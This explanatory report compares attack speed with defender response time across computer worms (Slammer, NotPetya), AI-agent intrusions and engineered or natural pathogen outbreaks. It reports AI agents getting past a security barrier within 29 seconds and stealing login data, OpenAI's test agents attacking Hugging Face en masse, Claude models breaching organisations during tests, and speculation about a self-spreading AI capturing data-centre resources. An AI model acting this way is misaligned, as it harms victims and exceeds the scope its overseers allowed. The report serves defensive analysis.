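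Even very good coverage can fail against a fast worm. Filters at the 100 largest providers leave only about 1% of the paths open, but a worm ten times as fast as the original still infects at least 18% of the vulnerable machines, however quickly the filters start. By a rough calculation, blocking 99% of the worm's attempts makes it spread about a hundred times more slowly. The number of infected machines, which would double every 83 seconds without filters, still doubles about ten times a day, growing more than a thousandfold.

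A large defender can therefore make good use of its size against a worm, as long as it does so before an outbreak. Together, the big providers carry nearly all the traffic, but somebody has to persuade them to install compatible filters and agree on when to use them, and it's impossible to negotiate that with forty companies in two minutes.

### NotPetya

Most of Slammer's victims got their machines back, but many victims of the NotPetya worm in June 2017 did not. NotPetya scrambled the files on each machine, left it unusable and displayed a ransom demand. Intruders had hidden the worm in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies use to file taxes in Ukraine. The US and British governments blamed Russia in February 2018 (Meyer, 2018, *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*).

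Merck, an American drug company, later sued its insurers over the attack. According to the Superior Court of New Jersey's Appellate Division, in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the worm infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds, about 20,000 within five minutes and more than 40,000 in the end. If it started from a single machine, the number of infected machines doubled about every 7 seconds in the first 90 seconds. The next doubling took up to three and a half minutes.

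The Danish shipping company Maersk had a similar experience. Its technology chief at the time, Adam Banks, told a conference that the worm infected 55,000 user devices and 7,000 servers within seven minutes, "when it basically ran out of things to infect". The exact numbers are doubtful, because Computer Weekly's report of his talk, *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief* (2019), also says Maersk had only 6,200 servers, about 3,500 of which were destroyed. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's head of information security the year after the attack, also said the worm did most of its damage within seven minutes, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019).

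Maersk's operations centre noticed that parts of the business were logging off or failing to start work. After ruling out national holidays and unusual weather, Banks decided to shut down the whole network. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025) that the shutdown took six to eight hours, though the magazine's *#Infosec19 Interview* (2019) gives it as more than two. Even if it took only two hours, the margin was about minus 113 minutes, not counting the time taken to detect the problem and decide what to do. Eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. According to the magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, Maersk needed several hours just to establish the cause of the attack.

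Estimates of the worldwide damage from NotPetya run to about $10 billion. Merck put its own losses at $1.4 billion, according to The Record's *Merck wins cyber-insurance lawsuit related to NotPetya attack*. Figures for Maersk range from $200 million to $700 million. The higher figure, which Banks gave in 2025, excludes lost revenue.

### What survived at Maersk

Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended partly on a power cut. The worm had wiped out every connected copy, including the backups, of the company's Active Directory, the Windows system that controls who can log in to what. But the office in Lagos, Nigeria, had lost electricity, so its copy was offline when the worm arrived. An administrator removed the hard drive, and the company sent its jet to collect it. Banks believes this saved up to four weeks. Restoring the directory still took nine days, and Powell thinks companies should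 aim for one day.

Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes and central data storage also survived, because the worm didn't infect them. With these and the Lagos drive, Maersk rebuilt most of its systems in about ten days, according to Shepherd's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*, although Banks says the business took three months to get fully back online. Meanwhile, employees organised themselves through WhatsApp on their own phones. Shipping volume fell by only about 20%, partly because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs papers later.

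In the first-strike argument's terms, this was the surviving reserve, but Maersk had planned very little of it. The Lagos drive survived because it was switched off, which would normally have been a fault.

Outside help also made Maersk's recovery much faster. The company brought in 10,000 extra people from IBM and Deloitte and borrowed engineers from companies that the attack had missed. They couldn't have prevented any infections, because the worm had finished spreading before anybody could call them. Maersk's files had a harm time of minutes, but the company itself could last for weeks, which was long enough for outside help to arrive. If the worm had also disabled the helpers, Maersk would have had far less to rebuild with.

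Maersk had installed the patch for one of the flaws that NotPetya used, but the worm had other ways to spread, and it obtained the login of an administrator with very wide powers. Banks guesses that if nobody had held such powers permanently, the worm would have reached 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000. Maersk has since installed a system that automatically disconnects suspicious machines. When a related worm later infected an employee's computer in Russia, it affected no other machine on the network. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Banks says the two attacks weren't identical.

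### Why no worm has destroyed the internet

On 10 January 2003, two weeks before the Slammer worm, *The Phoenix Recovery System* (Junqueira, Bhagwan et al., 2003) called the internet "highly vulnerable" to catastrophes in which a worm or virus destroys data on a significant percentage of all connected computers. No such catastrophe has happened in the more than twenty years since, although worms have spread fast enough to cause one.

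One reason is that a worm runs out of machines to infect. Slammer could infect only machines with a particular flaw in one Microsoft program, and only if their owners hadn't installed the patch that Microsoft had released about six months earlier. Using different kinds of software also limits the damage in this way, as it did at Maersk. This protection has weakened because a fast worm can find vulnerable machines even when they are rare. Moore and colleagues estimate that a worm like Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour, whereas slower worms posed little threat to populations that small.

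A fast worm is also easy to notice, and it hinders its own spread. Slammer's traffic congested the networks it spread through and made it obvious that something was wrong. Most of the companies that run the internet's main long-distance links kept their networks running throughout.

Attackers' motives probably matter as much. Criminals need victims who can still pay, and most governments depend on the same networks as their enemies. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries, including Russia, where it infected the oil company Rosneft. Slammer's unknown author could have included code to erase disks but, for whatever reason, did not. Moore and colleagues think the effects would probably have been far more severe if Slammer had carried a malicious payload, exploited a more widespread flaw or targeted a more popular service.

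Patches and varied software work against an attacker with any motive, but restraint is no protection against someone who wants the worst outcome.

### What AI could change

An AI system that could find its own way into each machine would not depend on a single flaw, so it would be less limited by the number of vulnerable machines. It would probably also spread much more slowly than Slammer. If each copy needed an hour to break into one more machine, the number of copies would double every hour and grow from one to a million in 20 hours. People could respond within that time if they noticed the attack.

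Their response would be harder, however. If every break-in looks different, the defence has no single pattern to filter and has to isolate infected machines one by one. As with the 20-minute limit, the outbreak then shrinks only if the defence isolates each machine, on average, before it infects another, which here means within an hour.

A copy of a large AI model is also much bigger than a worm like Slammer, which was 404 bytes. A 500-gigabyte model takes more than an hour to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and it then needs a powerful computer to run. This further limits the possible victims, mostly to data centres. The program that spreads could instead be small and get its instructions from a model running elsewhere, but the defender could then stop it by cutting off access to that model.

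An AI that needs computers to run on has little reason to destroy them, so its motives would differ from those behind NotPetya. If it spread, it would capture resources, and a few thousand machines in data centres could be worth more to it than 75,000 office database servers.

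## Intrusions run by AI agents: measured attack and response times

A worm uses the same method on every machine it reaches. Breaking into a particular company usually takes longer because the intruder has to look around, find a password or another weakness, and decide where to go next. Until recently, a person had to make the decisions at each step. AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps, can now make many of them, and security companies have begun to measure how long the agents take.

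### How quickly intruders move

*Breakout time* is the time from an intruder's first access to a network until it moves to a second system. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (CrowdStrike, 2026) gives an average of 29 minutes for 2025, with the fastest case at 27 seconds. The average was 48 minutes in the previous year's report and almost two hours in the 2018 report, according to *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026).

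The 29-minute average covers only criminal intrusions in which the intruder reached a second machine. It excludes government spies and any intruders whom defenders stopped on the first machine. It therefore measures how fast successful intruders move and can't show how often defenders succeed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026) reports that ReliaQuest, a rival company, found an average breakout time of 34 minutes among its customers. This is fairly close to CrowdStrike's average, but ReliaQuest's fastest case took four minutes, nearly nine times as long as CrowdStrike's fastest. Records are a poor guide because a company that watches more intrusions will see more extreme ones, and an all-time record can only fall.

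Reaching a second machine does no irreversible harm by itself, but stealing data does, because the victim can't recover every copy. Palo Alto Networks (2026) examined more than 750 major incidents that its response team, Unit 42, handled between October 2024 and September 2025. In the fastest quarter, intruders began taking data out within 72 minutes of getting in, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier. The sample probably contains few attacks that failed early, because Unit 42's clients had called for help with a serious incident.

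Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which steals or encrypts the data. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives the median time from break-in to hand-off as more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the second can start work as soon as it connects. A defender who gets a minor alarm in the morning therefore no longer has most of the working day to respond before the second group arrives.

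Other intruders go undetected for weeks or months. In Mandiant's investigations, the median *dwell time*, the time intruders spend in a network before anybody detects them, rose from 11 days to 14. For espionage, and for North Koreans who get IT jobs under false names, the median was 122 days. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, but organisations often keep records of network activity for only 90, so the evidence of how the intruder got in had disappeared long before anybody looked.

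All four companies sell faster detection or response, which gives them a reason to publicise alarming numbers. This probably affects which figure they choose, because the fastest quarter of thefts makes a better headline than the typical theft. AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, has nothing to sell and also thinks attackers are exploiting flaws sooner (*Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions*, 2026). But it cites other people's publications and evaluations, so it adds little independent evidence.

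Most of the 2025 figures also come from intrusions by people with good tools. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI.

### What changes when an agent does the work

On 21 October 2026, CrowdStrike described four attackers it had traced between May and August, all of whom used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Columbus describes one who attacked healthcare organisations in Argentina. A security barrier blocked the agent's first attempt, and 29 seconds later the agent switched to another approach. After another 17 minutes, it had stolen protected login data from the server that controls access to the network. The attacker got into at least 15 organisations and took medical records from at least one.

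An agent that changes tactics every 29 seconds could do so more than 120 times while defenders spent an hour on one countermeasure. It could try all the obvious tactics in that time, though it would soon run out of good ones.

Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's tracking of attackers, told Columbus that agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while people issue dozens an hour. He added that agents exploit known weaknesses, just faster. Amazon's security chief described an agent that completed a whole attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, though on a decoy system that Amazon had set up.

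IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO* reports another case, described by Unit 42's Sam Rubin, in which an agent worked through 50 flaws and routes of attack in one organisation within 10 hours. He thought people would have needed a couple of weeks. If that means ten eight-hour working days, the agent worked about eight times as fast as a human team, and the rest of its advantage came from working through the night. Nobody timed a human team for comparison, so the difference in speed is one expert's estimate.

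CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, exaggerated when he concluded in September that there is no breakout time left. In his own company's evidence, the Argentine agent needed 17 minutes after changing its approach to get the login data. That is too little time to hold a meeting, but enough for an automatic system to disconnect a machine if the owner trusts it to.

The cases may not be typical either. CrowdStrike could recognise these agents because the attackers had left their tools in publicly accessible folders, so more careful attackers are probably missing from the report. The company also counted three times as many agent-run intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the first, but some of that increase could come from better recognition. Agents are often easy to notice. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* summarises recent reports by Microsoft,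 Palo Alto Networks and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that such attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity.

### How quickly defenders respond

CrowdStrike used to recommend a "1-10-60" rule: detect an intruder within 1 minute, investigate within 10 and remove the problem within 60. Meyers now calls the rule "kind of dead". Even a defender who met all three targets would usually be too late to prevent a breakout that takes 29 minutes.

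Most defenders take much longer than the rule allows. ReliaQuest reports that manual containment takes 16 hours on average, compared with 4 minutes for its own automated product. According to ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches found that victims took an average of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days longer than the year before. This is compatible with Mandiant's 14 days because IBM's figure also includes containment, the two companies studied different breaches, and a few intrusions that last for years raise IBM's mean a lot but would barely change Mandiant's median.

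| From … to … | Time | Averaged over | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to second machine | 29 minutes (mean) | Criminal intrusions, 2025 | CrowdStrike |
| First access to theft of data | 72 minutes | Fastest quarter of major incidents, 2024–25 | Palo Alto Networks |
| First access to hand-off | 22 seconds (median) | Intrusions that changed hands, 2025 | Kutscher |
| First access to detection | 14 days (median) | Mandiant's investigations, 2025 | Kutscher |
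| Containment by hand | 16 hours (mean) | ReliaQuest's customers, 2025 | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Identification and containment | 247 days (mean) | Breaches in IBM's 2026 survey | ASIS International |

The rows describe different victims, so subtracting one from another, for example 16 hours from 72 minutes, does not give a typical response margin. The organisations that lost data in 72 minutes may have had unusually weak defences or faced unusually skilled attackers. Calculating a real margin requires both times from the same attack, and few victims publish them.

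### The DIVD breach

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a volunteer-run organisation that looks for flaws in software and warns the people who use it. On 21 September 2026, attackers got into its helpdesk system through two unpatched flaws. DIVD CSIRT, the institute's response team, describes the breach as an attack involving AI agents.

According to Columbus, DIVD detected the attack after 19 minutes, took 19 hours to mount its first response, and needed another 9 hours to contain the attackers. If these periods follow one another, the response time was 28 hours and 19 minutes. Detection took about 1% of that time, the 19 hours of planning took two-thirds, and carrying out the plan took the remaining third.

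The response margin depends on which harm the defender wants to prevent. The agents gained full control of the helpdesk system in seconds, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026). From there they read and copied data. DIVD hasn't published when the copying began, so the table uses an assumed time, that of Unit 42's fastest quarter.

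| Harm | Harm time | Response margin |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the helpdesk system | Seconds | About −28 hours |
| Theft of data | 72 minutes (assumed) | About −27 hours |
| Spread deeper into the network | More than 28 hours | Positive |

The last margin was positive largely because DIVD had already divided its network into segments. The segments did not protect the helpdesk system, but they kept the agents out of other parts of the network long enough for a slow response to be worthwhile. DIVD credits both the segments and its team's work after detection, and says that some damage was already done.

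Unlike in the invented example at the start, deciding beforehand would not have been enough to restore the margin here. Even with a ready-made plan and instant detection, DIVD would have needed 9 hours to contain the attackers, much too long to prevent a 72-minute theft. It would have had to speed up every step or keep less data where the helpdesk system could reach it.

DIVD is an unusual victim. Its responders are volunteers who had to gather in person, and a bank with staff on duty all night would presumably have started sooner. But they are also security specialists, and 19 minutes is an excellent detection time. The agent's clumsiness also helped them. DIVD called the attack "loud and very very messy", and found that the agent had interfered with its own work and left long explanatory comments in its code, which made it easier to reconstruct what it had done. A quieter agent could have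 done more harm even if it had worked more slowly.

DIVD also told the maker of the Zammad software about the two flaws and began to warn other organisations that used it. By 1 October, ten days after the attack, neither flaw had a fix, although upgrading to a newer version blocked the way in.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (all August 2026).

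| Date | Event | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks | 38 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside organisations publish their investigations | 46 |

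Hugging Face must have detected the attack within five days, because it had disclosed it by then. OpenAI, which ran the agents and was best placed to switch them off, identified them a week after the attack had ended, so the margin for stopping the attack at its source was minus 7 days. People who worry about a hidden first strike warn that the survivors might not know whom to fight. In this case OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents as the attacker, even though they weren't hiding from it in any elaborate way.

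Attribution matters less if the victim can protect itself without knowing who is attacking, for example by disconnecting its servers. Attribution matters more if the attack has many sources. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in an attack, so blocking one would have achieved little.

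In *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, Siddik (2026) writes that Hugging Face reported using a language model in its investigation to reconstruct thousands of the agents' actions within hours. But safety filters on commercial models blocked its analysis of the attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The same filters may slow down some attackers. Siddik treats the details as preliminary because they come from organisations involved in the incident.

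Anthropic found a similar problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reports that the company disclosed the breaches on 30 July and that the faulty tests dated back to April. Anthropic detected the breaches before disclosing them, so these dates give only an upper limit on how long they went unnoticed.

These cases suggest that the time defenders need to switch off their own agents also matters. A Russian news article, *Скорость автоматизированных атак растёт* ("The speed of automated attacks is growing"), describes a VentureBeat survey of 89 organisations that use or are testing agents. Those that gave each agent its own identity were almost twice as likely to say they could withdraw its access within minutes. If several agents share a login, stopping one may lock out the others and any employees who use that login.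 Giving each agent its own identity takes little effort beforehand but is hard to do during an attack.

### Why patches arrive late

Patching is a standing defence, but it protects a system only after someone discovers the flaw, the software's maker releases a fix, and the system's user installs it. Attackers may start at any point in this sequence.

In Mandiant's data, the first attack on a flaw came a mean of 7 days before the patch's release. Installing patches immediately would have been too late for any flaw attacked before its patch, but the mean doesn't show how many flaws that was. If attackers exploit nine flaws 3 days after the patch and one flaw 97 days before it, the mean is also 7 days before the patch, yet quick patching would have protected against nine of the ten.

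In CrowdStrike's data, attackers exploited 42% of flaws before anyone had disclosed them publicly (presumably counting only flaws that attackers used at all). For the other 58%, a defender had at least some chance to react first, though how quickly they had to act depended on the flaw. In one case, CrowdStrike saw a group linked to Belarus active just over 20 hours after disclosure. About 94% of the activity in the first 24 hours consisted of tests of publicly available code, so most of the early traffic was not a serious attack. CrowdStrike says the time between disclosure and exploitation was already shrinking before the most capable AI models appeared.

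Defenders took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to SecurityWeek's (2026) summary of Verizon's annual breach report. The figures cover a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, which organisations have most reason to patch quickly. Organisations fully patched only 26% of them, down from 38%. Verizon collects its data from police forces, forensic firms, insurers and others, so its figures depend less on one company's customers than the figures on breakout time do. The data end in October 2025 (CPO Magazine, 2026), so the AI systems of 2026 can't have caused the slowdown.

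The decline may reflect a larger workload rather than less effort. The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to patch than the year before. An organisation that patched 38% of 100 flaws one year and 26% of 150 the next would have fixed 38 and then 39. This rough calculation combines a median with an overall percentage, but it suggests that defenders fixed about as many flaws as before. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* also concludes that the number of flaws is growing while the capacity to deal with them stays flat.

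In June 2026, according to the same Russian article, the US cybersecurity agency told federal departments to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days, including flaws that attackers can exploit automatically. That deadline is one-fourteenth of the median patching time in Verizon's data, but it would still have been two days too late in the case of the Belarusian group.

### A contest on equal terms

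Agents that can attack in minutes may also be able to patch in minutes. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested this in 23 matches of 15 minutes each on a commercial training site. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable computers, and each team ran one agent to attack the other's computer and one to protect its own. All the agents used the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The matches produced 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence.

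| Result within 15 minutes | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got in | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| … and kept the service fully available | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| … and no attacker got in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

On the loosest definition of success, defence did almost twice as well as attack, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time if the true rates were equal. The gap disappears if the defender must keep its service running. The service was interrupted in 14 of the 25 cases in which an agent patched something. If the defender must also keep every attacker out, attack leads 13 to 7, but with so few matches the difference could easily be due to chance.

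The experiment is good evidence against the claim that AI automatically favours the attacker, but with only 46 attempts it could have missed a sizeable difference between the two sides. Alias Robotics, which led the experiment, makes the software that ran the agents and recommends that defenders adopt such software. The agents used a model from May 2025, which much stronger models have since replaced. More capable agents could produce quite different results, because in the most common outcome neither side captured anything and both kept their services running.

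The defending agent started at the same second as the attacker and had full administrator access to its own computer, so nobody had to notice an attack or ask for permission. The contest therefore tested only the action step and left out the planning that took DIVD 19 hours. The results suggest that agents can make the action step much faster, but break things in the process. Because the window was only 15 minutes, an attack or patch that would have succeeded later counts as a failure.

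The contest did measure both sides on the same clock, which is rare. Siddik's review compares three well-known indicators of AI's growing abilities: the number of working attacks on known flaws, success at apprentice-level security tasks, and the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Siddik warns that these are "not a common scale" and don't estimate the chance of real incidents. The review lists the speed and scale of automated action as a separate vulnerability, but none of the literature it cites for this has been peer-reviewed. Applying the equal speed-up condition requires knowing how much attackers and defenders have each sped up, and there is no accepted way to measure that yet.

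### Slow defenders inside a large total

Defenders respond unevenly, which even a good average would not show. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, distinguish leading-edge organisations from trailing-edge ones. Leading-edge organisations include Google, which used AI to find a flaw in a widely used database program and had it fixed before the release. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old software, have few security staff and patch late. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password.

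In a hypothetical group of 100 organisations, ten large ones own 90% of the resources and respond to an attack in 10 minutes. The other ninety own the remaining 10% and, like DIVD, need 28 hours. If the attack steals data after 72 minutes, the organisations that respond in time hold 90% of the group's resources but make up only 10% of its members. Someone who hears only that the defenders have 99% of the world's resources will probably think of the share of resources rather than the share of organisations.

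The large organisations can't easily use their speed to protect the small ones, since a technology company's security team has no access to a clinic's network. Some protection spreads to people who use Apple's devices or run their services on Google's computers. Murphy and Stone accept this, but point out that many customers add enough of their own software to need their own defences.

Neglecting security may have been reasonable, because skilled criminals are scarce and their time is expensive, so they leave many vulnerable organisations alone. In a hypothetical case, breaking into a small firm takes $20,000 worth of skilled work and brings in $5,000 on average, which makes the attack unprofitable. If an agent reduces the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes a profit of $4,000. Murphy and Stone expect such cost reductions to expose trailing-edge organisations to many more attacks. The Argentine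 campaign, whose victims included at least 15 healthcare organisations, fits their prediction.

The effect on the larger side as a whole depends on what the slow defenders control. If an attacker only robs them, 90% of the resources in the example remain untouched. But small organisations often run critical infrastructure, as Lohn noted, and a large company with excellent defences still needs electricity and water. An attacker can also use slow defenders' computers to attack others, so an attacker that wants to capture resources would start with the slow defenders.

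Firms that neglect security tend to spend much more on it after an attack. Murphy and Stone expect the same pattern with AI, with substantial damage first and investment afterwards. But if an attacker can run thousands of intrusions at once, most of the firms that lag in security would suffer that damage on the same day.

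## Engineered pathogens

A disease spreads far more slowly than a computer worm. One person usually takes days to infect the next, so an outbreak might double every three days, while Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds. But the response is slower too. A new vaccine takes months to develop, and even at that rate the outbreak could double dozens of times before the vaccine is ready.

Deliberate outbreaks are rare, so nearly all the evidence on timing comes from natural ones. In both cases, somebody has to notice the disease, identify it, limit its spread and develop a vaccine or treatment. But a natural disease may happen to be easy to control, and a defender shouldn't count on similar luck against an attacker.

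### When isolation is enough

The *reproduction number* is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Its starting value, before anybody is immune or takes precautions, is called R₀. The *generation time* is the average time between a person's infection and the infections that he or she causes. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give an approximate formula that connects them:

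doubling time ≈ ln(2) × generation time / (R₀ − 1).

If the generation time is 5 days and each person infects 2.16 others, cases double about every 3 days.

Fraser and colleagues asked when two simple measures can stop an outbreak: isolating people who have symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. The answer depends on R₀ and on θ, the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear or comes from people who never have any. If isolation prevents a fraction ε of the transmission that would follow symptoms, the reproduction number falls to

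R₀ × (1 − ε + εθ),

and the outbreak shrinks if this is below 1. With perfect isolation, the condition is θ < 1/R₀, which means that each person infects fewer than one other before feeling ill.

Suppose two diseases both have an R₀ of 3, and isolating people when symptoms appear prevents 90% of their later transmission. If 10% of a disease's transmission happens before symptoms, isolation lowers its reproduction number to 0.57 and the outbreak dies out. If 40% does, the number drops only to 1.38 and the outbreak keeps growing.

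| Infection | R₀ | Transmission before or without symptoms | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 (Hong Kong) | Under 11% | Effective isolation is enough |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | Under 20% | Isolation and contact tracing together are enough |
| Pandemic influenza | Under 21 | 30–50% | Very hard to control, even with both |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Over 80% | Both would have done little early on |

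SARS killed at least 800 people in 2003 before health authorities contained it. Patients seem to have been most infectious 5 to 10 days after they fell ill, so hospitals had several days to isolate them. In Hong Kong, the outbreak ended even though patients took two days or more to reach a hospital. The same delay would ruin the response to influenza, because people with influenza are infectious for only three or four days.

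The model assumes that everyone isolates as soon as symptoms appear, so it shows the best that these measures can achieve. Any delay has the same effect as a higher θ.

*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* cites an estimate that a third to a half of COVID-19 transmission came before symptoms. This is close to the limit for control by isolation. With an R₀ of 2.5, even perfect isolation of people with symptoms fails once that share exceeds 40%. The paper also notes that the share changes during an epidemic. When more sick people isolate, those without symptoms cause a larger part of the remaining transmission, so a figure from the middle of an epidemic shouldn't be used in a formula for its beginning.

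*Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, a 2020 review, describes a more pessimistic model. In the model, contact tracing and isolation stopped an outbreak with an R₀ above 2.5 only if less than 1% of transmission came before symptoms.

Control measures can limit an outbreak even when they are imperfect. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* simulates bird flu spreading between people, with an R₀ of 1.1 and 40% of infections causing no symptoms. Tracing 40% of contacts, combined with self-isolation by those who fall ill, cuts the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10, and the largest from 5,705 to under 1,000. This is an easy case because a disease with an R₀ of 1.1 can barely spread.

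### How long the COVID-19 vaccines took

When isolation and tracing aren't enough, the usual hope is a vaccine. The COVID-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed against a new disease.

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design of their vaccine | 2 |
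| 16 March 2020 | The first volunteers receive it | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech begin large trials of whether their vaccines work | 198 |
| 2 December 2020 | Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 326 |
| Around early November 2021 | Half the world's people have had at least one dose | About 660 |

(Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020, but before any large trial had shown that it worked.)

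Designing the vaccine took two days. Most of the other 324 days went on testing it and preparing to manufacture it. By the time Britain authorised it, laboratories had confirmed more than 60 million cases worldwide. Distribution then took about as long as development. By the time half the world's people had received a dose, fewer than one in ten people in the poorest countries had.

Governments shortened some of these steps by paying companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so production could overlap with testing. A rich defender can save time this way if it accepts that it may have to throw the doses away. This is one of the few ways a larger share of resources directly speeds up the response.

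### The 100 Days Mission

In 2021, the G7 countries endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. For vaccines, this means having one ready to produce at scale. If a vaccine were ready on day 100 and distribution then went as it did for COVID-19, half the world's people would have a first dose around day 434.

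The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026), published in January, calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas". Funding for research on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in 2024, and in 2025 the United States closed programmes that were developing new vaccines and antiviral drugs. Treatments had the largest cuts. There was some progress, including more capacity in Africa to make vaccines and approve medicines, but the systems for starting a rapid response remained under-tested. The secretariat, which tracks progress towards the target, is due to close in March 2027.

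In September, Norway and Britain together pledged up to $240 million to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for much of this vaccine research. CEPI (2026) argues that scientists now know how to develop a vaccine against a new virus much faster than before, but need steady funding to stay ready.

### What can happen in 100 days

If cases double every 3 days, one case would become 8.6 billion after 33 doublings, or about 100 days. That is more than the world's population. A real outbreak slows down before that, because it runs out of people to infect and the others become more careful, but a vaccine on day 100 would still come too late for most people.

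If other measures lengthen the doubling time to 30 days, cases grow only tenfold in 100 days. An outbreak with 1,000 cases when vaccine work begins would have about 10,000 when the vaccine is ready.

Fraser and colleagues' formula, with a generation time of 5 days, gives a reproduction number of 2.16 for an outbreak that doubles every 3 days and 1.12 for one that doubles every 30 days. So preventing about 48% of transmission is enough to make the outbreak double ten times as slowly, and preventing 54% makes it shrink. Even if a vaccine meets the 100-day target, other measures have to slow the outbreak until it is ready, but they don't have to be nearly perfect.

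### A test of the target in 2026

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire ebolavirus. No vaccine against Bundibugyo had been approved. The dates and counts in the table come from the World Health Organization (WHO, 2026), New Vision's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026), CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026), Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo* and allAfrica's *First Vaccine Designed for Bundibugyo Ebolavirus Begins Efficacy Testing in DRC* (2026).

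| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the declaration | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | | 22 | 534 (including Uganda) |
| 24 July | First volunteer receives a vaccine designed for this virus, in Oxford | 70 | |
| 23 August | The 100 days are over | 100 | |
| 13 September | | 121 | Over 7,200 |
| 23 October | Trial of the existing Zaire vaccine, Ervebo, begins in Congo | 161 | |
| 30 November | The Oxford vaccine enters the same trial | 199 | Over 12,100 |

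Progress on the new vaccine was almost exactly as fast as in 2020, when the first volunteers received a dose on day 65 and the large trials began on day 198. The comparison is rough because one count of days starts with a genetic sequence and the other with an official declaration. The Oxford team went from concept to clinical trial in eight weeks, and its partner in India has already made about 620,000 doses. But on day 199 nobody knew whether the vaccine worked. The first results are due in January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Trial of Experimental Vaccine Against Deadly Bundibugyo Strain Begins*.

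Ervebo is the more worrying case. It was already licensed, so it needed no development, and laboratory and animal tests suggest that it may also give some protection against Bundibugyo virus. Yet its trial began only on day 161. In this outbreak, at least, some of the delay came from steps other than inventing a vaccine.

Confirmed cases grew about 13-fold in the 99 days from 6 June to 13 September, doubling roughly every 26 days. This is close to the slower outbreak in the worked example, and growth had slowed further by November. If cases had doubled every 3 days, there would have been no time for a trial. Even at the actual growth rate, nearly 6,000 people had died by the end of November.

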